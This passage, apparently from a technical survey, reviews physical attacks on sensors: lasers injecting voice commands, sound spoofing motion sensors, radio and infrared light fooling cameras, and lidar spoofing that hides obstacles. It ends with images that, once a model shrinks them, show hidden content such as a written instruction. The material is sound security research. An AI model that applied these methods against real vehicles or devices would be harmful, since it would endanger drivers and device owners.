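At a threshold of 0.85, the layer stopped 43.2% of false wakes and the model alone stopped 55.3%, but the model alone also rejected about a fifth of the difficult requests. The layer at 0.85 still did better on every measure in the table than the model alone at 0.90, so it did more than exchange one kind of error for the other.

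The paper's most striking figure, a 54% reduction in errors, applies only to a small set of cases that the model alone had got wrong every time. The results in the table include some of the interactions the layer had learned from, so they probably overstate its performance. Silence is also ambiguous, since a user who says nothing may be satisfied with the answer.

With the layer, about 59% of false wakes in the main test still led to a response. The layer also acts only after the assistant has transcribed the speech, so it can prevent an unwanted answer but not the recording.

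## Sensors that respond to the wrong kind of energy

Ultrasonic commands reach the microphone as sound, but a laser can produce a signal in a microphone without any sound. Sound can also make a motion sensor report that a stationary phone is moving. In such cases, the energy moves the sensor's parts or gets into its wiring, and the software receives a reading that looks like any other.

### Laser light on a microphone

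In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at the small opening that lets sound into a microphone. They varied the laser's brightness the way a recorded command would vary the air pressure if played aloud. The microphone's output followed the brightness, and the voice assistant processed it as speech.

Light avoids the steep loss that limits ultrasonic commands, because the recovered speech is proportional to the strength of the light, not to its square. A laser beam also spreads very little, and a lens can focus it on a distant target.

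The team tested 17 products that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant. At 30 centimetres, every product accepted commands at some power between 0.5 and 60 milliwatts. United States law limits consumer laser pointers to 5 milliwatts, although some that the team bought emitted up to 1 watt. For the longer distances in the table, a device had to recognise all four test commands three times in a row.

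| Device | Range at 5 milliwatts | Range at 60 milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| Google Home, Echo Plus (first generation) | At least 110 m | At least 50 m |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 70 m | At least 50 m |
| Echo Plus (second generation) | 50 m | At least 50 m |
| Google Home Mini, iPad (sixth generation) | Needs more power | 20 m |
| iPhone XR | Needs more power | 10 m |
| Galaxy S9, Pixel 2 | Needs more power | 5 m |

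"At least" means that the corridor was too short to measure the device's maximum range. The corridor used for the stronger laser was only 50 metres long, so some devices appear to have a shorter range at higher power.

These distances required a telephoto lens, a tripod and careful aiming by hand. In a more realistic test, the team aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a fourth-floor office window sill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, even though wind made the beam wobble.

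The attacker must be able to see the microphone's opening, so an opaque cover stops the attack. A phone that someone is carrying is also hard to hit. The owner may notice the spot of light, the device's indicator or its spoken reply. An infrared laser leaves no visible spot, but Sugawara and colleagues tested one only at 30 centimetres because invisible beams can damage people's eyes. They also tried a laser torch whose beam covered the whole speaker, which avoided the need for precise aiming. It worked at about 10 metres with 1 watt.

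The effect of a command depended on what the owner had connected. The smart speakers would unlock doors for any voice, though some locks also required a PIN. One popular lock allowed unlimited wrong guesses, so an attacker could try all 10,000 four-digit codes with a synthetic voice in about 36 hours. The speaker would answer every wrong guess, but the attacker could turn its volume down first. The team could also unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine stopped when they shifted out of park.

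### Heat or electric current

Sugawara and colleagues considered two explanations for why microphones respond to light. The photoelectric explanation is that light reaches the small amplifier chip beside the membrane and frees electrons in its silicon, creating a current that the chip processes as if it came from the membrane. The photoacoustic explanation is that light heats the membrane and makes it move.

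To test these explanations, researchers opened a microphone and aimed a tiny spot of light at each part. Light on the chip produced the strongest signal. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that signal disappeared, but the membrane still responded to light, so both effects seemed to contribute.

Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, measured how much each effect contributes. They split the heating effect in two and modelled the microphone's output voltage as a sum:

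$$V \approx G_w\,(w_{\text{bend}} + w_{\text{air}}) + G_I\,I$$

Here w_bend is how far the membrane moves because its materials expand unequally when heated. The heated membrane also warms the air beside it, which expands and pushes the membrane a distance w_air. I is the current in the chip, and the two G terms convert movement and current into voltage.

The researchers first used an infrared laser with a wavelength of 1,470 nanometres. Light beyond about 1,100 nanometres has too little energy to free electrons in silicon, so the chip produced no current and only the heating effects remained. They then lowered the air pressure to a tenth of normal, which removed most of the push from the air and left mainly the bending. Letting the air back in showed how much its push contributed, and switching to shorter wavelengths added the current.

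How a laser produces a false signal in a microphone depends on the light's wavelength. With a blue laser, expanding air was the main cause in seven of eight commercial microphone models. With near-infrared light at 904 nanometres, the main cause in six of the eight was current in the chip, which produced a signal 2 to 100 times stronger than the heating effects did. Most membranes absorb blue light but let much of the infrared through to the chip. The infrared laser shut down two models, which recovered a few seconds after it was turned off.

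These results help explain the 2020 experiment. Seven of the eight models have a protective coating on the chip, which did not stop infrared light well. Sugawara and colleagues had opened the one model without the coating, so its chip was unusually exposed. Most of their attacks also used a blue laser, so the light probably delivered the commands mainly by heating air.

Cyr and colleagues tested microphones as separate components, and the products in the 2020 study all date from 2019 or earlier. In *METAGUARDIAN*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) tested a laser attack on smart devices, but their aim was to show that an opaque cover blocks it. Microphones therefore still respond to lasers, but these studies do not show how far away a laser could control a speaker on sale today.

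Ordinary light is very unlikely to trigger a voice command by accident. The microphone responds to changes in brightness, so it should register steady sunlight as silence and a flickering lamp as a faint hum at most. To register as a spoken command, the light's brightness would have to vary in the pattern of speech.

### Sound on motion sensors

An accelerometer measures changes in a device's speed or direction, and phones and fitness trackers use it to detect tilt and count steps. It contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the sensor converts that displacement into a voltage.

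The mass has a resonant frequency, at which small, well-timed pushes build up into a large movement, as they do on a playground swing. Sound at that frequency can shake the mass while the device itself stays still. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, described the result as

$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_1 A_0 \cos(2\pi F t + \varphi)$$

where ŝ is the measured acceleration, s is the real acceleration, and A₀, F and φ are the strength, frequency and timing of the sound. A₁ measures how well sound at that frequency moves the mass and is greatest at resonance. When the team shook an accelerometer and played sound at it at the same time, its output was the sum of the two, as the equation predicts.

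The false vibration is thousands of cycles a second, far faster than the movements that a phone needs to measure. The sensor's low-pass filter should remove it, but two design faults can let it affect the reading:

- **A weak filter:** some of the vibration gets through, and the digitiser samples it too slowly. Aliasing then turns it into a slow false movement. If every sample catches the wave at the same point, the sensor reports a constant acceleration.
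- **An overloaded amplifier:** the vibration exceeds the amplifier's range, and the amplifier cuts off more of the wave on one side than on the other. The average is then no longer zero, and the filter lets that average through as a steady acceleration.

An attacker can shape the false reading by varying the sound. Trippel and colleagues made the graph of a sensor's output spell "WALNUT". They could control the output of sensors with an overloaded amplifier for as long as the sound played, but that of digital sensors with a weak filter for only a second or two, because the time between samples varied slightly.

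Researchers tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with a loudspeaker 10 centimetres away playing at about 110 decibels. Seventeen models gave false readings. Fifteen gave fluctuating ones, 13 gave steady ones, and some gave both. The largest false reading was 7.9 g, almost eight times the acceleration due to gravity. The three unaffected models were all automotive sensors made by Murata. The company's other two models were off by no more than 0.15 g.

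Most of the resonant frequencies were between 2 and 11 kHz, so people nearby would hear a loud, piercing tone but would have no reason to suspect that it was changing a sensor's reading.

In one demonstration, a $5 loudspeaker made a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour. In another, a phone played a specially made music file through its own loudspeaker, and the sound changed the reading from the phone's accelerometer, which an app was using to steer a toy car. The second attack needs no line of sight and no equipment near the victim, because the loudspeaker and the sensor are in the same phone.

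Gyroscopes, which measure rotation, also rely on a small moving mass. Researchers knew by 2017 that sound could disable them, and later gained similar control over their readings.

Everyday noise is unlikely to do the same through the air, because it would have to be very loud at the sensor and match the sensor's resonant frequency. Accidental errors are more likely to come from vibration that reaches the sensor through solid parts, such as the resonating circuit board that developers described to Xiao and colleagues.

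### False motion that blurs a camera

Many cameras use accelerometers and gyroscopes to keep pictures sharp. If the camera moves during an exposure, an image stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the pixels the other way. When sound makes the motion sensors register a movement that is not happening, the stabiliser corrects for it anyway and blurs the picture.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, used this to mislead object detectors, the software that finds and labels things such as cars and pedestrians in a picture. They calculated the blur from a false sideways acceleration as

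$$L = \frac{f\,a\,T^2}{2u}$$

where L is how far the image shifts, f is the focal length of the lens, a is the false acceleration, T is the exposure time and u is the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time quadruples the blur, so a camera should be more vulnerable in dim light. A false rotation turns the image by an angle equal to the reported speed of rotation multiplied by T, whatever the distance to the object.

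A false rotation can shift the image far more than a false acceleration. For a phone camera with a focal length of 5 millimetres, an exposure of a fiftieth of a second and a car 10 metres away, this formula gives a shift of about a thousandth of a millimetre, or roughly one pixel, for a false acceleration of 1 g. A false rotation of 57 degrees a second would move a point that lies 1,000 pixels from the centre by about 20 pixels.

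Ji and colleagues looked for blurs that would make a detector miss an object, report one that was not there or mislabel a real one. A search program tried different false motions and used the detector's answers and confidence scores to choose what to try next, so the team did not need to know how the detector worked.

The researchers first digitally added the blur to road pictures and ran five detectors on them, including one from Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. They then played sound at a Samsung S20 phone in a moving vehicle and ran detectors on the pictures it took.

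| Aim | Success with simulated blur | Success with sound on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98.3% |
| Create a false object | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Change an object's label | 95.1% | 43.1% |

Hiding an object is easiest because many kinds of blur destroy the outline that a detector relies on. Creating a false object requires a blur that happens to resemble something. The 87.9% success rate in simulation includes any false object that would matter to a driver. When the team tried to create a particular kind of object, the average success rate was between 17% and 46%, depending on the detector and the set of pictures.

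The phone test shows that the whole chain works, from sound to a wrong label, and that sound could manipulate the motion sensors in a phone released in 2020. But no vehicle braked or steered because of the results. A later version of the study, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, found that the blur also affected two programs that detect lane markings.

Ji and colleagues suggest placing a loudspeaker by the road, attaching one to the vehicle or taking over one already inside it. The attacker would also need to study a camera of the same model. Sound does not need a clear line of sight, but it weakens quickly with distance. To match the sound level that Trippel and colleagues produced from 10 centimetres away, a small loudspeaker five metres away would need to be about 34 decibels more powerful, unless it focused the sound into a beam. A loudspeaker on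 or inside the vehicle therefore seems more practical than one at the roadside.

Ji and colleagues argue that background noise is too weak to matter. Such noise did not prevent the attack in their moving-vehicle test, but the test does not rule out noise blurring a picture by itself. Everyday sound does slightly affect stabilised cameras. The Decoder's *AI uses vibrations in smartphone cameras image stabilizing to eavesdrop* describes research in which sound shook phone lenses, leaving distortions in video from which software could recover information about the sound. The sound moved the lens directly rather than through a false motion reading. People could not see the distortions, so they were probably much too small to hide a car from a detector.

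### Radio waves in microphones and cameras

Any wire or metal track on a circuit board can act as an antenna. A radio wave produces a small voltage in it, which adds to the signal the wire is meant to carry. Interference can therefore enter the circuit without affecting the sensor's moving parts. The effect is strongest when the wave's frequency suits the length and layout of the wire.

Radio waves vary much faster than speech, but amplifiers and protective diodes in the digitiser can recover a slow signal from a radio carrier because they are non-linear, according to Giechaskiel and Rasmussen. A microphone recovers speech from ultrasound in much the same way. Foo Kune and colleagues used radio signals in 2013 to change what a microphone recorded. They also made implantable heart devices withhold pacing pulses or deliver unnecessary shocks.

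In cameras, the effect depends on the type of image sensor. A CCD (charge-coupled device), which is still common in scientific and industrial cameras, passes the charge from its pixels one after another through a shared output. An attacker who times the interference to this sequence can change chosen pixels to add a pattern, such as a false object, to the picture.

CMOS image sensors are harder to control this precisely because they usually read many pixels at once, but interference can still disturb the readout. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe scattered pixels with wrong values and rows that are lost on their way to the processor.

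A missing row also produces coloured strips, often purple. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the software works out the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. When a row is lost, the software matches the remaining pixels with the wrong filters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, found a different fault in a small CMOS camera attached to a Raspberry Pi. Semi-transparent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture, and their spacing changed with the injected signal. No rows were missing, so the researchers think the interference changed the pixel values directly, but they have not established how. They could control the general pattern of the bands, but drawing a chosen object would require much more control.

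The equipment was a signal generator, a 3-watt amplifier and an antenna about 5 centimetres from the camera's cable. The camera photographed 93 street scenes shown on a screen, with and without interference, and six object detectors analysed the pictures. The table shows recall, the share of real objects that a detector found, and mean average precision, an overall accuracy score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections.

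| Detector | Recall: normal | Recall: interference | Precision score: normal | Precision score: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | 0.513 | 0.775 | 0.632 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.750 | 0.555 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| YOLOv10 | 0.774 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.672 |
| YOLO11 | 0.709 | 0.550 | 0.774 | 0.647 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.793 |
| DETR | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.724 | 0.657 |

The four YOLO detectors missed many more objects, while Faster R-CNN found almost as many as before. The YOLO detectors were the smallest versions of their models, made to run quickly on modest hardware, so the difference may come from their size rather than their design. YOLOv8 missed more objects but was right more often about the ones it reported.

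Radio waves can pass through many materials, so the attacker does not need a line of sight. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen expected electromagnetic attacks to have a longer theoretical range than those using light or sound, but in these camera experiments the antenna was never more than 20 centimetres away, while the laser worked at 110 metres. The camera in the rainbow study has an old sensor design and an exposed cable, so the results do not show how a current car camera would respond. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used the same sensor for most of their work and tested others mainly to see whether pixels shielded from light could reveal an attack.

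A device that meets the standards for ordinary interference can still be vulnerable to deliberate attacks, as earlier research cited by Zhang, Yang and colleagues found. A strong transmitter very close to a camera could also interfere with it by accident. A handheld two-way radio can transmit at a few watts, about as much as the equipment in these experiments. But it would have to use a frequency that the cable picks up well, and it would be more likely to cause noisy pixels or missing rows than rainbow bands, which appeared only when the researchers tuned the signal precisely.

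## Invisible light, cameras and lidar

Near-infrared light enters a camera through the lens, while radio interference has to get into the wiring. Some car cameras are built to record this light so that they work better at night. Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with infrared pulses. Researchers have used near-infrared light to make driving software report traffic lights and obstacles that were not there, and to make it miss real ones.

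### Why cameras record near-infrared light

An image sensor is a grid of silicon cells. Light frees electrons in the silicon, and the camera measures the resulting charge. A photon, the smallest unit of light, can free an electron only if it carries enough energy, which depends on the wavelength:

$$E = \frac{1240}{\lambda}$$

E is the energy in electronvolts and λ is the wavelength in nanometres. Silicon needs about 1.12 electronvolts to absorb a photon, so its limit is about 1,100 nanometres, as in the microphone chips. A photon at 850 nanometres carries 1.46 electronvolts, which is easily enough for silicon to detect but too little for most people to see.

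Human vision has no sharp cut-off between red and infrared light. For *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) asked 100 men and 100 women aged 18 to 50 whether they could see near-infrared lights. Seven could see wavelengths above 780 nanometres, and nobody could see any above 900. The researchers still used 780 to 850 nanometres for most of their attacks because cameras register those wavelengths more strongly, so a few drivers might notice a glow.

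The red, green and blue filters over a camera's pixels separate visible colours well but let some near-infrared light through. On the sensor that Kühr and colleagues used, more red and blue pixels than green ones reached high values around a bright infrared source, and red and blue together make magenta. If mainly the red filter lets the light through, the light looks red. Wang and colleagues say the light looks magenta because its wavelength is close to red, but that does not explain the blue in magenta.

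Some carmakers leave out the separate filter that would block near-infrared light from reaching the camera. Wang and colleagues estimated that it would add $100 to $150 to a camera costing about $1,000, and a self-driving car has at least six cameras. The filter would also block useful near-infrared light from the moon, headlights and halogen lamps, which lets a camera use a shorter exposure at night. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that this light also helps cameras detect lane markings, and that Mobileye and Mercedes have chosen cameras that remain sensitive to it.

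Infrared attacks work only on some cars, because some cameras block infrared light. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment in which visible LEDs and lasers blinded a camera but infrared LEDs did not, because the camera had a filter.

### A red light that the driver cannot see

Wang and colleagues tested a complete commercial car, a Tesla Model 3. They put infrared LEDs inside a model traffic light about 30 centimetres long. People saw an unlit lamp, but the car's display showed a red light and, when the LEDs were brighter, a stop line. The car recognised the model as a traffic light even though it was much smaller than a real one.

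The attack worked from at most about 10 metres, which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers in 0.7 seconds. A false red light could cause sudden braking, but the test recorded only what appeared on the display.

The team then tried to make the Tesla detect objects that weren't there. The car combined pictures from three forward-facing cameras, so the team blinded two of them with infrared light and used a drone to shine smaller infrared lights at the third. There was one vehicle ahead, but the display showed a car, a truck and a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues think the software mistook the drone's lights for a vehicle's rear lights. The car warned the driver only when the team blinded all three cameras, so it gave no alert while it displayed the false objects.

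Infrared lights can also disrupt a car's estimate of its own position. Where satellite signals are weak, a car can track its movement by matching distinctive points from one camera image to the next. Wang and colleagues placed 74 blinking infrared LEDs around an indoor car park and drove a Lincoln fitted with a self-driving system through it at walking to jogging pace. The LEDs looked alike, so the software matched one LED to another. The route it calculated had gaps and at one point showed the car rising into the air.

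These results from 2021 show that near-infrared light could affect a product on the road, not just a laboratory model, but a current Tesla may respond differently. The attack on the three cameras required a drone hovering in front of the car, where other drivers could see and hear it.

### Invisible patterns on traffic signs

In later studies, researchers shone infrared light onto traffic signs instead of into the camera, so an attacker would not have to aim at a moving car. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared lasers to make software misread signs. According to Zimmer and colleagues, an attacker using such methods could cause a mistake but not choose which one.

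Zimmer and colleagues gained that control by printing a pattern of small squares on transparent film and placing it in front of an infrared lamp. The squares cast shadows on the sign, and the light that passed between them changed the sign's colour in the camera's picture. The equipment cost less than $50 and fitted in a box 20 centimetres long. A search program tried different patterns and kept the changes that moved a classifier (software that names what is in a picture) towards the chosen wrong answer.

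The team tested the patterns in a basement and a car park, with the lamp two metres from the sign and the camera usually four to nine metres away. They then drove a car past the sign, starting 30 metres away. Every pattern worked in the basement. The table shows the outdoor results.

| Aim | Camera standing still | Driving past at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit look lower | 90% | 98% |
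| Make a speed limit look higher | 80% | 90% |
| Make a stop sign look like a speed limit | 100% | 84.5% |
| Cause any wrong reading | 100% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 85.7% |

The column for the stationary camera shows the share of the ten patterns that worked, so 80% means eight patterns. The column for the driving test shows the share of video frames in which the software made the intended mistake.

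The light on the sign measured about 1,000 lux in both places, roughly the level on a very cloudy day. Sunlight can be many times brighter, and it drowns out the infrared pattern. In simulations, the attack caused a stop sign to be misread as a speed limit sign 73% of the time at 1,000 lux, 57% at 3,000 and 15% at 4,000. The attack is therefore mainly a risk in shade, in poor weather and after dark. Headlights did not noticeably weaken it, because regulations limit how much of their light can reach the height of a sign.

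A pattern also works less well on software it was not made for. In simulated tests, patterns designed for one classifier fooled others 56% to 77% of the time. Zimmer and colleagues tested only openly available models, not any carmaker's own system. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi.

### A spinning infrared display

In 2026, Kühr and colleagues built a display from a small fan with infrared LEDs on its blades. When the fan spins, a camera records the moving lights as a solid shape, much as people see a circle when someone whirls a sparkler. The spinning blades look almost transparent to people nearby. The display can change its pattern or switch off between cars.

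The camera records the whole shape only if its exposure lasts at least one turn of the fan:

$$t_{\text{exp}} \ge \frac{1}{f_{\text{rot}}}$$

Here t_exp is the exposure time and f_rot is the number of turns per second. At 50 turns a second, the exposure must last at least a fiftieth of a second, which is plausible at dusk. In bright daylight a camera may expose for only a thousandth of a second, so the fan would have to turn 1,000 times a second. Kühr and colleagues therefore ruled out attacks in bright daylight and tested the display indoors and at night.

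They placed it in front of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign and tested 12 models that classify or detect signs. The table shows how often some of these models misread the stop sign in indoor tests with a 30-centimetre display showing a full circle.

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
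| ViT-32 | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO11 and Faster R-CNN were trained on everyday pictures, and the other five models in this table were trained on German traffic signs. Faster R-CNN recognised the sign at every distance when the display showed a circle, but missed it in every frame at 20 metres when the display showed two separate wedges.

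Most of the models read the sign correctly again at close range, where its lettering fills more of the picture. That may be too late to help much, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the last five metres in about a third of a second. The attack also depended on placement, and when the team moved the display away from the position their simulation had chosen, ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in only 1% of frames at 5 metres and 5% at 10 metres.

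The team also attached a 15-centimetre version to a speed-limit sign in an indoor car park and drove towards it at up to 10 kilometres an hour. Over five runs with seven models, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%. The wide range suggests that an attacker who does not know which model a car uses cannot count on success.

### Why a misread frame may not mislead a car

Zimmer, Kühr and their colleagues tested how software read pictures, not how a car drove. A car may also compare several frames, check a map or use a sign it recognised earlier. The researchers argue that a car would probably brake if a sign showed 20 km/h but its map showed 80. Following the lower limit would prevent speeding if a false sign showed a higher one, but unexpected braking is also dangerous.

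Evidence from commercial products suggests that memory helps protect against attacks. Security Boulevard's *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* also summarises a study of commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked every time on a particular function of one system, but the results did not carry over to commercial systems in general. An important reason was that these systems remember where they have detected signs.

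Hiding a sign is probably harder if the car stores the signs it reads. One correct reading could be enough for the car to store the sign, so the attack has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable. But a false sign could do more harm if the car keeps it in memory after a brief mistake.

### Flicker that a camera records as stripes

An attacker can also use visible light that flickers too fast for people to notice. A camera with a rolling shutter reads the picture row by row, so different rows can record the same lamp in different colours.

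*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* presents GhostStripe, an attack that puts coloured stripes on a traffic sign. The camera in its tests is also in the reference design for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. It has 1,088 rows and takes 30 microseconds to read each one, so it starts the last row about 33 milliseconds after the first. If a sign covers 200 rows, the camera scans it in 6 milliseconds. To produce five stripes on the sign, a lamp has to change colour every 1.2 milliseconds, or more than 800 times a second.

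The value recorded in each row depends on the average light during its exposure:

$$g(v) = \frac{1}{t_{\text{exp}}} \int_{v\,t_{\text{ro}}}^{v\,t_{\text{ro}} + t_{\text{exp}}} f(t)\,dt$$

Here v is the row number, t_ro is the time between consecutive rows, f(t) is the lamp's brightness at time t, and g(v) is the lamp's average brightness while row v collects light. Neighbouring stripes remain distinct with an exposure of one millisecond, but with 20 milliseconds each row would average many colour changes and the stripes would mostly disappear. Flicker attacks therefore suit the short exposures cameras use in daylight, when the spinning infrared display does not work, though the lamp must also be bright enough to show up against sunlight.

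Earlier flicker attacks worked on single pictures, but a car's camera records about 30 a second. If the lamp and the camera are out of step, the stripes roll across the sign and the classifier's output keeps changing, which a car could treat as a fault. GhostStripe keeps the stripes on the sign by matching the lamp to the camera's frame rate and tracking the car. One version needs no access to the car but cannot control which wrong output the classifier gives. The other lets the attacker choose the output, but someone must first attach a sensor to the power cable of the car's camera.

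The researchers drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour on partly cloudy days. The attack without access to the car made the classifier misread the sign in 81.5% of frames on average when the researchers knew the classifier's internals and 73.4% when they did not, but the most common wrong answer appeared in only about half of the frames. The attack with access produced the chosen answer, "priority road", in about 83% of frames. The often-quoted rates of 94% and 97% come from the best runs.

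GhostStripe's error rate depended heavily on the sign. With a yield sign, the version without access to the car caused errors in 54.8% of frames when the team knew the classifier's internals and in none when they did not. The team tested GhostStripe on a real car camera, a detector and a small classifier, but not on a system that controlled the car.

### How lidar measures distance

Unlike a camera, which receives light from the scene, lidar fires short infrared laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how the results form a point cloud, a three-dimensional map in which each point has a position and a brightness. Software then looks for groups of points shaped like cars, people or other obstacles.

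The distance d to an object follows from the time t between the pulse and its echo:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

A lidar calculates distance by multiplying an echo's return time by the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and dividing by two because the light travels there and back. Each metre of distance therefore adds about 6.7 nanoseconds to the return time. An echo from a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the lidar can record a point only 10 metres away.

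Suppose an attacker stands 20 metres from the car. A lidar pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach the attacker, and a reply takes another 67 to return. If the attacker replies at once, the false point appears at 20 metres, and any delay moves it further away. To create a point at 10 metres, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and send the false pulse at that instant, before the real pulse arrives.

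The attacker must also time the pulses to match the lidar's scan, because where each point appears depends on where the lidar is pointing. Early equipment could add up to about 200 points. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a set of tests for lidar software, a later system could inject up to 4,200 points in any shape. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack that altered 99% of the points across an 83-degree sector, about 7,000 in total.

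### How a false echo makes an object disappear

A lidar ignores echoes that seem to come from very close by, since these may come from its own housing. *You Can't See Me* (2022) used this rule to hide objects. If the minimum distance is one metre, for example, an attacker can send a pulse that arrives less than 6.7 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. The lidar accepts this false echo in place of the real one and then discards it as too close, so neither appears in the point cloud. In indoor tests, this worked even when the lidar was set to record two echoes for each pulse.

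Another method needs less precise timing. The attacker fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, so a false echo is almost always present when the lidar measures returning light. Points at random distances replace the real ones, and the software can no longer detect the shape of a car or a person. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that the false points look just like real ones in the finished point cloud, which makes the original scene very hard to recover.

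Radio interference offers a different route. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used it to hide an object from a lidar five metres away without aiming precisely.

### Tests on newer lidar and moving cars

Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses unpredictably. If an attacker's guess about the timing is wrong by 100 nanoseconds, a false point moves by 15 metres, so a planned shape breaks up into scattered points. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses with a particular gap between them and accepting only echoes with the same gap. *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that these features make it much harder to add a chosen shape.

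Secret gaps between a lidar's pulses do not stop an attacker from hiding an object. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, found that very rapid pulses can match the secret gap by chance. Faster pulses match more often but overheat the attacker's laser. The team used partial knowledge of the lidar's scan to fire only when the lidar faced the area they wanted to hide, which gave the laser time to cool. On three commercial lidars, this removed more than 96% of points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

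The same study addressed a major weakness of earlier experiments, in which the target had moved at no more than 5 kilometres an hour and the laser had been at most 15 metres away. Sato and colleagues used an infrared camera to find the lidar by its own laser light and a motor to keep their laser pointed at it. This let them aim from 110 metres away at a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour.

At that speed, the basic rapid-pulse attack hid an object at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as its braking distance. The version for fingerprinted pulses worked every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away, when a car that detected the object could in principle still stop. The team also added more than 1,000 false points at 60 kilometres an hour, but that method depends on predicting when the lidar will fire, so random timing can defeat it.

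In a separate test, Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, controlled a small vehicle. With the laser on, the vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and drove into a mock car. This is stronger evidence of danger than a classifier's wrong answer, because the error passed through the whole driving system. But Sato and colleagues ran the removal test at 5 kilometres an hour, at night and on a private road, with an older Velodyne lidar. Nobody has shown in one experiment that attacking a newer lidar on a self-driving car at normal speed would cause a crash.

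Their roadside attack also assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that lidar attacks generally need precise aim and continuous contact with the sensor, which is hard to maintain when the target moves. The automatic aiming system makes this easier, but it is far bulkier and more complex than an infrared lamp beside a sign.

Whether an attack on a car's lidar causes a crash depends partly on how much the car relies on lidar. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision if the software gives lidar more weight than the other sensors and the attack continues as the car gets close. A camera that recognises the obstacle could prevent the crash if the software gives its data enough weight.

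Lidar attacks can also mislead a car about where it is. Some cars estimate their position by matching each new point cloud to earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, note that ordinary false points often fail to disrupt this matching in cities and indoors, because the many real walls and corners still match. They moved the false points from one scan to the next to pull the estimate off course, and this attack succeeded much more often in those places than ordinary false points did.

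### Light that causes faults without an attacker

A mirror can cause lidar errors without any electronics. Lidar calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so if a mirror redirects the pulse, the reflected object appears in the wrong place. If no echo returns, the point cloud may have a gap where the mirror is. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to add and remove objects, and the resulting errors made Autoware drive dangerously in simulations. Large windows and polished vehicles can reflect lidar pulses in the same way by accident.

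Sunlight also contains near-infrared light, which adds a steady background signal in the lidar's detector and can hide weak echoes from distant or dark objects. This usually shortens the lidar's range or produces a few stray points rather than a false object, because sunlight does not arrive in pulses timed like echoes from a solid object.

Pulses from another car's lidar are more likely to resemble real echoes. According to Sato and colleagues, manufacturers introduced pulse fingerprinting for this reason, and its value against attackers was a side effect. Two lidars that fire independently will usually drift out of step, so their interference should produce scattered points more often than a stable false object. Heavy traffic still creates more chances for a mistake.

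Ordinary lights can cause problems for cameras. Many LED traffic lights and electronic signs switch on and off rapidly, and a camera with a very short exposure can photograph one while it is off. *PaniCar* (2025) examines the threat that emergency vehicle lights pose to driver-assistance systems.

Lidar can also harm other people's cameras. In 2025 there were reports that car lidar had permanently damaged phone cameras pointed at it from close range. A camera lens can concentrate a laser beam on a few pixels and destroy them, even if the beam meets the safety limits for human eyes. The beam is invisible, so someone filming a new car may not notice the danger.

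## Images that change when a model shrinks them

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model, either to save computing power or to fit a size the model accepts. An attacker can prepare an image whose content changes when it is shrunk. The person who uploads it sees the original, while the model receives a smaller picture that may show, for example, a different animal or a written instruction.

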